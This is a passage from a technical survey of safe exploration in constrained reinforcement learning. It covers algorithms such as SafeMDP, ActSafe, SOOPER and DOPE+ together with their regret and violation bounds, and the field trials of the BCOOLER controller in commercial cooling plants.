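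They instead require that, if an operator recalls the agent at a random moment, it can return to its starting state with at least probability δ. This condition applies to whole policies, because a list of acceptable states and actions can't express it. For example, crossing a ledge that gives way one time in a hundred may be acceptable once but not a thousand times. The agent must also know enough to find the route back. If the route is either north or south and a wrong guess is fatal, the agent needs to know which.

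Averaging over the possibilities can hide the danger completely. Suppose the only way home is up a slope. The rover can either always climb it, with probability 0.8, or never climb it. In an averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and the rover can keep trying, so its chance v of getting home satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 1. The true chance is 0.8.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It keeps the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain step. For the slope, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, so the equation becomes v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6. This estimate is too low, so it may keep the rover from places it could have gone, but it never overstates the chance of return.

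The agent first computes the policy with the highest estimated chance of getting home. It then finds the policy that explores most while keeping that chance at or above the threshold δ. In a simulation on 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain, a rover that could descend steep slopes but not climb them explored for 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
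|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The constraint improved exploration here, because the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 98% requirement to the averaged model did as badly as the unconstrained one. Lowering the requirement from 98% to 70% more than quadrupled how much the rover learned, but it allowed a 30% chance of losing the rover, which few space agencies would accept.

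### Safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine the return condition with SafeOpt. Their agent knows where each action leads, but not which states meet the minimum. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats these steps:

1. Use SafeOpt's rule to find all states that are certain to meet the minimum.
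2. Keep those that the agent can enter in one step from the region it has already certified, and from which a path through acceptable states leads back to that region.
3. Among these and the states certified earlier, find the expanders and choose the one with the widest confidence range.
4. Walk there by the shortest safe path, take a measurement and update the ranges.

The agent stops when no expander has a range wider than a chosen accuracy. With high probability, every state it visits meets the minimum, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified everything it can safely reach, up to that accuracy.

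On a simulated Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe slope. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version that ignored the minimum crossed a crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action. A version without expanders was safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds. For this test, Turchetta and colleagues used the Gaussian process instead of L to certify states, and used narrower confidence ranges than their theorem requires. However, they set the maximum slope at 25 degrees, below the 30 degrees the rover could climb.

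Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because doubling the number of measurements multiplies the computing time by about eight. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) proposed a faster method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. It estimates each state's value as a weighted average of nearby measurements and stores running totals, so a new measurement changes only a few entries, however much data the agent already has. On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 squares, the new method took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. It had no violations, compared with one for the older method, and its final policy earned an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57.

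Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, while the older one certified 674. But the grid has only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of different safe squares. This makes the threefold gain in coverage harder to accept than the gain in speed.

The method also needs more measurements, which is not worthwhile if each one requires driving a real rover. Its confidence ranges never shrink to zero, because averaging over neighbours blurs real differences between them. With the settings from the experiments, the theorem allows the final policy's return to fall short of the best safe policy's by 16 or more, out of a maximum of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

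### Enlarging a set of policies

A walking robot has infinitely many states, and nobody can say exactly where each action leads. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, therefore certify whole policies instead of states. The requirement is a limit on the average total cost of a run, and the agent works as follows:

1. Start with one or more policies that are known to meet the limit.
2. Fit a model of how the system moves, with a confidence range for every prediction. Any model that stays within these ranges is plausible.
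3. Certify a policy if its average cost is within the limit under every plausible model.
4. Among the certified policies, run the one that should pass through the situations where the model is least certain. Ignore the reward.
5. Update the model. Narrower ranges rule out some of the bad possibilities, so more policies qualify.
6. After a set number of runs, start choosing the certified policy with the highest reward.

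An agent that skipped step 4 and pursued reward from the start could settle on the best policy certified so far and never collect the data needed to certify a better one.

In simulated tasks with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten exploratory runs, while a version that used only the best-guess model did. However, ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. Violations fell sharply compared with earlier methods, although one of those methods earned slightly more reward. The violation count excludes a warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which the agent didn't have to meet the limit. The warm-up supplied less than 5% of the data, but it still requires a setting where violations do no harm.

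### Falling back before the budget runs out

ActSafe's exploratory runs ignore the reward, so they may earn very little of it. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), avoids a separate exploration phase. It starts with a cautious policy, called the prior policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to pessimistic estimates of the cost of the action and of following the prior policy afterwards. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget.

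Suppose the budget is 10 and the run has already cost 6. The next action may cost 2, and falling back to the prior policy may then cost 3. The total is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, so the agent refuses the action and the prior policy chooses instead. The action alone would have brought the cost to 8, but the agent would have had no guarantee of finishing within the budget.

When the agent refuses an action, it can still fall back on the prior policy because the previous action passed the same test. Suppose the run had cost 5 before the previous action, that action could cost at most 1, and the prior policy could cost at most 3.5 after it. The total was at most 9.5, so the prior policy can still finish within the limit from the present state. As the agent learns more about how the system moves, its pessimistic estimates fall. If it learns that the prior policy would cost at most 1.5 after the refused action,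 the total drops from 11 to 9.5 and the agent may take the action in a later run.

The fallback's pessimistic cost is still an average, so an unlucky run can go over the budget. SOOPER's theorem gives a high-probability bound on the average cost of each policy the agent runs.

The agent trains inside its learned model, where a run ends as soon as an action fails the test. In SAILR, which also hands over to a backup policy, the designer chooses the reward for ending a run this way. SOOPER instead sets this reward to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. If the estimate is 20, the agent learns to avoid the handover only where it can safely earn more than 20. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average regret per run shrinks towards zero.

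SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks in which the prior policy had been trained with the wrong physics. On all five, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and its reward was at least about as high as that of any other method that met the limit. SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing actions 60 times a second. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its limit during training and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward.

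### Testing a policy on several models at once

Finding the worst of all plausible models is usually impossible in practice. SOOPER approximates it by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost, which can make the agent too cautious. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw models at random and require the policy to meet the limit with a safety margin in each one.

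Suppose the limit is 10, the margin is 1, and three sampled models predict average costs of 5, 7 and 9.5 for a policy. The mean is about 7.2, but the agent rejects the policy because 9.5 is above 9, the limit minus the margin. As data arrive, the agent adjusts each sampled model to fit within the current confidence ranges. If the third prediction drops to 8.8, the policy becomes available.

The guarantee holds only if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If one model in 100 is close enough, 299 samples give a 95% chance of including one. If only one in 22,000 is, the same chance requires about 66,000 samples. Accepting a looser match reduces the number of samples needed but requires a larger margin, which also grows with the square of the length of a run. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer samples than the theory requires were enough in practice.

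They also replace the exploration bonus with a second constraint, which requires each run to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, this constraint changes nothing. When no acceptable policy can satisfy it, the agent has learned what it can and stops exploring.

On the pendulum and cart tasks, their agent met the limit in every round and came close to the best possible reward, while a version that checked only the average model violated the limit on both. They also trained a physical model race car on a similar task, starting from recorded drives. In three repetitions, the agent improved on its starting policy and kept collision energy within the limit, while a version that averaged its cost estimates had higher costs during training. Three and five repetitions on a model car are encouraging, but too few to reveal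 a failure that happens once in fifty training runs.

Gaps between acceptable policies also limit this method. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal result only among policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of acceptable policies. If the car can pass the tyres safely on the left or on the right, but every policy in between hits them, an agent that starts on the left may never discover that the right is faster.

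### Moving freely away from a limit

An agent that expands its region of acceptable behaviour spends much of its time near the edge, where a badly designed safety layer can trap it. ATACOM, a safety layer for robots, reduces the part of a movement that points towards a limit. It also reduces movements away from the limit, so a robot that gets close has trouble leaving. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead check whether an action would bring the robot closer to each limit, and ignore the limits it would move the robot away from. This keeps ATACOM's safety guarantee if the model of the robot and its limits is perfect.

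In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 repetitions each, robots learned faster with directional constraints than with the original layer. Violations were close to zero with both, though somewhat higher with directional constraints early in training. In the most realistic air hockey task, the robot's faster movements caused small violations because the layer's model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

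### If an assumption is wrong

The guarantees all hold with high probability, but only under the conditions in the table. "Calibrated" means the true values lie within the confidence ranges as often as the method assumes.

| Method | What it guarantees while learning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Every setting tried meets the minimum | A correct limit on the rate of change, calibrated ranges, an acceptable setting |
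| SafeMDP | Every state visited meets the minimum | The same for states, plus known and predictable results of actions and a way back between the starting states |
| ActSafe | Every policy run meets the limit on average | Smooth movement and costs, calibrated ranges, an acceptable policy |
| SOOPER | Every policy run meets the limit on average | The same, with a prior policy that is acceptable under every model plausible at the start |
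| Sampling-based method | Every policy run meets the limit on average | A starting model with a known maximum error, a policy that meets the limit with room to spare under every model within that error, enough sampled models |

In the dial example, the agent can violate the minimum if one of these conditions fails. If the engineer believes that the output changes by at most 1 per unit instead of 2, the agent certifies every setting up to 8 after its first trials at setting 4, and may then try setting 8, where the output is only 9. The agent also wrongly certifies setting 8 if its range for the output at setting 6 is too optimistic, such as 14 to 15 when the output is really 12.6. If setting 4 was never acceptable, the first trial already violates the minimum.

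Erring on the side of caution reduces performance. Suppose the dial has only whole-number settings and the engineer gives a limit of 4 per unit. The agent then needs an output of at least 14 to move up one setting. It moves from setting 4 to setting 5 but stops there because the output is only 13.8, even though settings 6 and 7 are also acceptable.

Calibration is the hardest condition to check with neural networks. Networks trained on the same data can make similar wrong predictions about a situation the data don't cover, and the agent would then treat that situation as familiar. The proofs assume calibrated ranges, so they don't apply in this case.

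If a result falls clearly below the minimum, an assumption has probably failed, but the algorithm may not respond to the result. SafeMDP, for example, never withdraws a certificate, because it combines each new confidence range with all the earlier ones so that the certified region can't shrink. An engineer who sees such a result should stop the agent and recheck every setting or state certified under the same assumption.

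## What it costs never to violate a constraint while learning

SOOPER guarantees that every policy the agent runs will meet the limit on average, but as a result the agent earns less reward and takes longer to learn. Theorists have studied these effects mostly in constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) with S states, A actions, H steps per run and K runs. Each step's reward and cost usually lie between 0 and 1, and the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors except where shown.

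### Two ways to count violations

Suppose the minimum is an average output of 6, and an agent uses a policy that averages 0 in one run and a policy that averages 12 in the next. In a cancelling count, the surplus of 6 makes up for the shortfall of 6 and the total violation is 0. In a non-cancelling count, surpluses don't matter and the total is 6. With m as the minimum and V_k as the average result of the policy used in run k, the two counts are

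cancelling: max(0, Σ (m − V_k))

non-cancelling: Σ max(0, m − V_k)

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses both measures of constraint violation and notes that the weaker one allows "error cancellations". A bound on the measure that doesn't allow cancellation also bounds the weaker one, but the reverse isn't true.

Many early guarantees used the cancelling count because it suits Lagrangian methods. In the earlier example with actions X (reward 10, output 0) and Y (reward 4, output 8), the Lagrange multiplier on output rose each round by 0.05 times the shortfall, or fell by 0.05 times the surplus. The multiplier is therefore at least 0.05 times the cancelling count (total shortfall minus total surplus), so a proof that the multiplier stays below some level also bounds the cancelling count, though not the individual shortfalls.

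In that example, the cancelling count was 16 after 100 rounds and still 16 after 1,000. The non-cancelling count rose from 162 to 1,512 because the agent kept returning to X.

Regret can cancel too, since a policy that breaks the minimum may earn more than the best permitted one, and those gains can offset losses in other rounds. Over 1,000 rounds the agent earned 5,512, while the best permitted policy would have earned 5,500 on average. Its regret was −12 because some rounds broke the minimum.

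Methods based on linear programming had non-cancelling bounds that grow like √K by 2020. Lagrangian methods, which most deep-learning algorithms for CMDPs follow, had no non-cancelling bound that grows more slowly than K until *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proved one that grows like K^0.93. Reducing the average violation per run to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs under a √K bound, but about 200 trillion times as many under a K^0.93 bound.

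A non-cancelling count of zero means that every policy the agent used met the minimum on average, though individual runs may still fall short.

### Why the agent needs a policy to start from

Suppose the agent has two buttons and doesn't know which is X and which is Y. To average at least 6 in its first run, it must press Y with probability at least 0.75. To guarantee this whichever button is Y, it would have to press each button with probability at least 0.75, which is impossible. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) makes the same point about a stricter problem, where an agent can't rule out unsafe states and actions in its first run unless some behaviour is already known to be safe.

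Designers of zero-violation algorithms therefore supply a baseline policy that meets the minimum with room to spare. This room is the Slater gap:

ξ = (baseline's average result) − m

For a cost constraint, the gap is the limit minus the baseline's average cost. If the baseline always presses Y, the gap is 8 − 6 = 2.

As in EpsMix, the agent can use this room to try an untested policy in some of its runs. If that policy may fall short of the minimum by u, the agent can choose it with probability at most ξ/(ξ + u). With a possible shortfall of 6, the agent can try the policy in at most one run in four if the gap ξ is 2, one in 13 if it is 0.5, and none if there is no gap.

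A small gap ξ also slows the agent down later. Suppose the best permitted policy meets the minimum exactly, but the agent's pessimistic estimate of its result is still w too low. The agent must then run the baseline instead with probability w/(ξ + w). If w is 0.5, it runs the baseline 20% of the time when the gap is 2, and 50% of the time when the gap is 0.5. Each of these runs can lose up to H in reward. Since w shrinks roughly like 1/√k after k runs, the losses over K runs add up to roughly H√K/ξ, and most of the bounds below have this form.

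This suggests that a very cautious baseline can be a better starting point than one that earns more but only just meets the minimum.

### Pessimism about the constraint, optimism about the reward

OptPess-LP, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), was the first algorithm to combine zero violation with regret that grows like √K. Bura and colleagues improved on it in 2022 with DOPE. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, then refined DOPE into DOPE+, which works as follows:

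1. Follow the baseline for the first K₀ runs.
2. Use all the data so far to compute a confidence range for every reward, cost and transition probability.
3. Raise each cost estimate to the top of its range, then add an allowance U for not knowing exactly where actions lead.
4. Raise each reward estimate by a bonus that is larger for unfamiliar actions and grows in proportion to H/ξ.
5. Use linear programming to find the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest raised reward, while keeping the raised cost within the limit.
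6. Run this policy once and go back to step 2.

Without the allowance U, step 5 could pick a plausible but wrong model in which a dangerous policy has a low cost. U is large enough that, with high probability, the raised cost is at least the true cost whichever plausible model the program picks.

But raising the costs also discourages the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, including those the best policy would take. The bonus in step 4 compensates by making the estimated value of some permitted mixture of the baseline and the best policy at least as high as the best policy's true value.

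Early on, the allowance is so large that no policy passes the check in step 5. Even the baseline fails it, although the agent can still follow the baseline because it knows the baseline's true cost. Yu and colleagues prove that about

K₀ = H³S²A/ξ²

baseline runs are enough for the baseline to pass. Halving the gap quadruples this number. For a warehouse with 21 stock levels and 231 pairs of stock level and order, a run of twelve months and a gap of 1, the formula gives more than eight million runs. This is an upper bound, and fewer may do, but it may help explain why OptPess-LP never left its baseline in the conservative-exploration test described earlier.

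| Algorithm | Main term of the regret | Change from the previous algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/ξ | |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/ξ | Smaller by a factor of √S |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 √(S²AK)/ξ | Smaller by a factor of √H |

DOPE+'s regret is proportional to the number of states and the square root of the number of runs, and inversely proportional to the gap.

DOPE+ gained its factor of √H from a tighter allowance. DOPE allows for a wrong prediction of the next state changing the remaining cost by as much as H at every step, which gives a variance of H² per step and H³ over all H steps. But the total cost of a run lies between 0 and H, so its variance can't be more than about H². Yu and colleagues use this to set a smaller U. They also correct a minor error in DOPE that could let the allowance grow as data came in.

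They compared the two algorithms on a three-state problem, using 200,000 runs of 30 steps and repeating the experiment five times. DOPE+ had the lower regret, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. But the theorem's formula for U includes a term of at least 10,000H²S² divided by the number of trials. In this problem, that term would still be above 400 per step after 200,000 trials, while the limit for a whole run is below 30. With a term that large, no policy could have passed the check, so they presumably used smaller constants in the experiment than the proof requires.

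### Problems with too many states to list

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless for a robot with billions of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that d known features describe each state and action, and that the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in these features. Its algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, is the first for such problems to combine zero violation in every run's policy with regret that grows like √K.

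The algorithm scores each action by its optimistic reward estimate plus λ times its pessimistic estimate for the constraint, and gives higher-scoring actions a higher probability. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each run, the algorithm repeatedly halves the search range to find roughly the smallest λ at which the pessimistic estimate meets the minimum. If even the largest λ fails, the agent follows the baseline. Unlike the multiplier in a Lagrangian method, λ doesn't drift from run to run, and the agent never runs a policy that fails the check.

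With high probability, the regret is at most

H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + H⁴√(d⁵K)/ξ

The first term is the loss from learning that the agent would incur even without a constraint. The second comes from following the baseline while the agent is unsure of it, and grows only logarithmically with the number of runs. The third, the loss from pessimism, is dH²/ξ times the first. With ten features (d), ten steps (H) and a gap (ξ) of 1, that factor is 1,000. None of the terms depends on the number of states.

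OPSE-LCMDP's computing time also grows only polynomially. An earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem needed computing time that grew like K^H, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 runs of ten steps, and it still allowed violations. But OPSE-LCMDP's search relies on a single λ, so the method handles just one constraint, and the proof requires every run to start in the same state. Kitamura and colleagues observed no violations in experiments on several simulated problems.

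### Several objectives at once

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) consider agents with several rewards, such as speed and energy efficiency, and a user who says how much each matters. The best safe policy may be worse than some unsafe policy on every objective. Listing the best trade-offs and then deleting the unsafe ones would therefore miss it, because the unsafe policy would have kept it off the list.

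Their algorithm, CSTRL, allows any number of constraints and, like EpsMix, picks at random before each run between the baseline and its own proposal. If c is the pessimistic cost of the proposed policy, τ the limit and c_b the baseline's cost, the agent follows the baseline with probability

(c − τ)/(c − c_b)

whenever c is above τ. With a limit of 10, a baseline cost of 6 and a pessimistic cost of 14, this is one half, and the average cost is at most 10. In the first run, the agent assumes that its proposal will cost as much as possible. If that is 20, it follows the baseline 71% of the time and can try its own proposal in the other 29%. A long opening phase with only the baseline is therefore a feature of DOPE+'s design, and other zero-violation algorithms can do without it.

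Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy meets its limits. As with EpsMix, though, it meets them only on average over the random choice. An expert who wouldn't accept that should prefer an algorithm such as DOPE+, which checks the policy it will actually run.

For limits on total cost, the main term in CSTRL's final loss after T rounds, measured on the user's combined objective, is

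(H/ξ)² · H³√(S³A/T)

where ξ is the smallest gap if all constraints are alike. The loss shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds but grows with the inverse square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore requires 16 times as many rounds for the same accuracy, compared with four times as many runs for the main term of DOPE+. Each round also takes one run for the combined objective and another for every separate objective. A second version explores before the user has stated any preference and can then compute a policy for any preference without new trials. Its bound is larger by a factor of about H√S.

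An expert may have a good baseline without knowing its exact costs. The agent can then run the baseline until its margin is clear, which takes at most

1 + 8d²ln(4nT/δ)/ξ²

runs. Here d is the largest possible cost, n the number of constraints and δ the permitted probability of error. With one constraint, a largest cost of 20, a gap of 4, 100,000 rounds and δ at 5%, that is about 3,180 runs. With a gap of 2, it is about 12,700.

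If the expert has no baseline, the agent must search for one and can violate the constraint during the search. Li and colleagues prove that the total non-cancelling violation of the main policies then stays below a fixed bound, however long learning continues. That bound can be large because the search may take on the order of (H⁴S²A + nd²)/ξ² runs, where ξ is now the largest gap that any policy achieves on all constraints at once.

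### Constraints that apply at every step

Shi and colleagues require every transition to meet the limit. Their agent starts with a known set of safe behaviour and knows which next states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. They argue that the agent needs this knowledge because, as with minimums that every run must meet, omitting a possible next state makes the agent unsafe, and including an impossible one can keep it from the best action. For problems with d features, the regret is at most dH³√(dK)/Δ, where Δ is a safety parameter with a role similar to that of the gap.

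*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that some safe policy exists from the starting state, and doesn't supply any safe behaviour to its algorithm, SVAE. SVAE keeps an action available until the data show that its average cost is above the limit or that it can lead to a state with no safe action. DOPE+ does the opposite and treats an uncertain action's cost as high.

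SVAE therefore violates the constraint while it learns. Over all steps, its non-cancelling violation is at most

H√(SAK) + S²AH²

so the average per run shrinks like 1/√K. If every action above the limit exceeds it by at least Δ_c, the bound improves to SAH/Δ_c + S²AH², which grows only logarithmically with the number of runs.

Its regret is at most

√(SAH · min(V, K·Var)) + S√(AH³ · min(K, C)) + S²AH²

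The first term depends on how much returns vary by chance. Var is the largest variance of the return under any safe policy, and V is the variance the agent encounters before its first unsafe action in each run. The second term depends on C, which measures how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions, and the third is a fixed start-up loss.

Suppose the limit is 0.5. An action with an average cost of 0.6 contributes 1/0.1² = 100 to C. An action with a low immediate cost but a 1% chance of leading to a state whose only action costs 0.6 contributes 100/0.01 = 10,000. The second action is harder to identify because the agent rarely reaches the state where it could observe the danger.

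A constraint can also make the rewards easier to learn. If every action with random consequences is unsafe, the returns of the remaining policies may hardly vary, and the first term becomes small. Zuo and colleagues construct families of problems with the same rewards and transitions, in which changing the costs raises this variance from zero to its maximum.

### How much data a strict minimum takes

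Sometimes only the final policy has to meet the minimum. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two versions of this goal. In both, the policy's return must be within ε of the best permitted return. Under relaxed feasibility, the constrained result may also be up to ε below the minimum. Under strict feasibility, it must meet the minimum. The agent can ask the simulator what happens after any action in any state, and the numbers of samples it needs are

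relaxed: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

Here γ is the discount factor and ζ is the largest Slater gap any policy achieves. The relaxed version needs no more samples than an unconstrained problem. The strict version needs 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total, this factor is 4 if the gap is half of that total and 100 if it is a tenth.

The agent needs the extra samples to keep a safety margin. To be sure of meeting a minimum of 6 despite errors in its estimates, it might aim for 6.1. In the example with X and Y, it could do this by replacing 5% of the best permitted policy's runs with "always Y", which lowers the average reward by 0.075. In general, a margin of Δ requires giving a share Δ/ζ of the runs to the policy with the largest gap, and each of these runs can lose up to 1/(1 − γ) in reward. To keep the loss below ε, the margin can be at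 most εζ(1 − γ). The agent must therefore estimate results to within εζ(1 − γ) instead of ε, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better under strict feasibility, so a strict minimum is harder to learn than one with a small tolerance. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same kind of margin for long-run averages, and its sample requirement also grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

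A real agent can't jump to any state, but Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that this makes little difference to the rates. Their agent learns by acting and needs about SAH³/ε² runs under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. The "zero violation" in their strict result applies to the policy the agent returns at the end. During learning, they bound only the cancelling count.

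### Where the bounds don't yet meet

A lower bound is a loss or a number of samples that every algorithm must meet or exceed on at least one problem of a given kind. The table compares lower bounds with what the algorithms achieve.

| Guarantee | Upper bound | Lower bound | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy meets the limit on average (DOPE+) | H^2.5 S√(AK)/ξ | H^1.5 √(SAK) | (H/ξ)√S |
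| Every step is safe (Shi and colleagues) | dH³√(dK)/Δ | The larger of dH√K and H/Δ² | H²√d/Δ for many runs |
| Cost of identifying unsafe actions (SVAE) | S√(AH³ · min(K, C)) | √(SAH · min(K, C)) | H√S |
| Final policy within a small tolerance | SAH³/ε² runs | The same | None |
| Final policy strictly meets the limit | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) runs | The same, from the discounted problem | None |

The lower bound for DOPE+ comes from problems without a constraint, so it can't show how much reward an agent loses because of the constraint. If the gap is a fixed share of H, the remaining factor is about √S. SVAE's lower bound holds only for limited ranges of variance and C, but it shows that an agent can lose reward identifying unsafe actions even if safe returns don't vary.

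Some dependence on the gap is unavoidable for zero-violation algorithms. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound for bandit problems, where regret is at least on the order of √(AK) or 1/ξ², whichever is larger. Halving the gap quadruples the 1/ξ² term, which doesn't grow with the number of runs.

Nobody has shown whether a small gap ξ must also increase the part of the regret that keeps growing with K. All the zero-violation algorithms that Kitamura and colleagues list have regret of order √K/ξ, while the lower bound would allow √K. If the expert's baseline only just meets the minimum, learning would be slow throughout at the first rate, but only at the start at the second.

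## When the expert's constraints are wrong, conflicting or incomplete

The guarantees described so far assume that the expert's constraint is correct. If it is wrong, an agent can satisfy it and still waste money or do harm. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such problems in working buildings in unusual detail. DeepMind and Google ran the paper's trials with Trane, a supplier of building controls. At that time, researchers had tested most learning controllers for buildings only in simulation.

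### Two cooling plants

The agent, BCOOLER, ran the chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning, at a university and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each plant already had a controller that followed rules written by engineers. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. It earned a higher reward when the plant used less energy.

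The experts supplied 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later measurements. A program can check a limit on a setting before sending the setting to the plant. A limit on a measurement, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45°F (about 7°C), requires a prediction, because the result also depends on the weather and the demand for cooling. BCOOLER made each decision as follows:

1. Generate about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the constraints on settings. Without those constraints, even a coarse grid would contain about 10 million.
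2. Use ten neural networks to predict each combination's energy use and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement will reach in the next 15 minutes.
3. Add the spread of the ten predictions (their standard deviation) to their average, and discard the combination if the sum exceeds the limit. With a limit of 45°F, an average of 44.2 with a spread of 0.5 passes, but an average of 44.6 with a spread of 0.6 does not.
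4. In 95% of decisions, choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5%, pick one at random, favouring combinations that might use little energy but whose energy use is uncertain.

The agent therefore explored about 14 times a day, and only among combinations that had passed the filter. When exploring, it was optimistic about energy use but still pessimistic about the constraints. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, also from DeepMind, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) write that developers have to negotiate with the facility's operators over how much the agent explores, because the operators often want it to start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible. They built a simulator partly to get around this.

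In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and the existing controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. Engineers had tuned the existing controllers before the trials, so the savings at an average plant might be larger.

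Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, classes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. Rawat assigns the 9% saving to the university and the 13% saving to the commercial building, going by the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites. These savings are large compared with the 1% or 2% by which Rawat finds that learned controllers typically improve on well-tuned predecessors in production systems. But the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment ran near full capacity and the controller had fewer options, so the savings over a hot summer could well be smaller.

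### Limits that nobody had written down

The facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to list every limit in advance because they had never had to state their requirements as formulas. Some of the formulas were complicated. For example, one set the upper limit for a temperature by combining six other quantities, some of which could change over time.

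The managers also accepted small breaches of the limits on measurements, but the researchers found it very hard to get them to say how heavily to penalize a breach of a given size. A penalty would have required those numbers, while the filter needed only the limits. This is a practical argument for constraints, in addition to the arguments about accountability and tuning.

The trials had a simple safeguard against missing constraints. Trane or the researchers could switch BCOOLER off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. This works for harm that people notice quickly, but less well for slow damage, such as extra wear on a pump.

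Because managers can recognise a violation, another possible repair is for the program to learn constraints from their verdicts instead of inferring them from an expert's behaviour. In *TraCeS* (2025), people only label whole runs, and the program estimates how much each step contributed to a violation. A manager could then mark Tuesday afternoon as unacceptable without saying which rule it broke. The method presumably still needs some unacceptable runs to learn from, which someone has to find in old records or produce in a simulator.

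### Limits that left nothing to choose

In some rounds, the filter discarded every combination of settings. Constraints that are each reasonable can easily have this effect when combined. Suppose each running chiller needs at least 900 gallons of water a minute, the pipes can carry at most 2,500 gallons a minute, and at least three chillers must run on hot days. An engineer who checked these rules in pairs would find no conflict, but three chillers need at least 2,700 gallons a minute, so the three rules together leave no permitted setting on a hot day.

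When this happened, BCOOLER handed control back to the existing controller. The researchers then traced the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to change them. The handover keeps the building cool, but it doesn't guarantee that the plant stays within the limits, because the existing controller broke some of them too.

Uncertainty can also leave the set empty. If the networks disagree strongly, the margin in step 3 may exclude every combination even though the limits are compatible. DOPE+ has the same problem in its early runs, when its allowance for uncertainty is so large that no policy passes. A developer can tell the two causes apart by running the filter again without the margin. If some combinations now pass, the agent needs better predictions. If none pass and the predictions are sound, the experts need to change a rule.

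Checking for conflicts before the agent takes control would also help. A program can apply all the constraints to each situation in the plant's records and count the combinations still allowed. This would have caught the hot-day conflict, as long as the records included a hot day.

### Limits that were too tight

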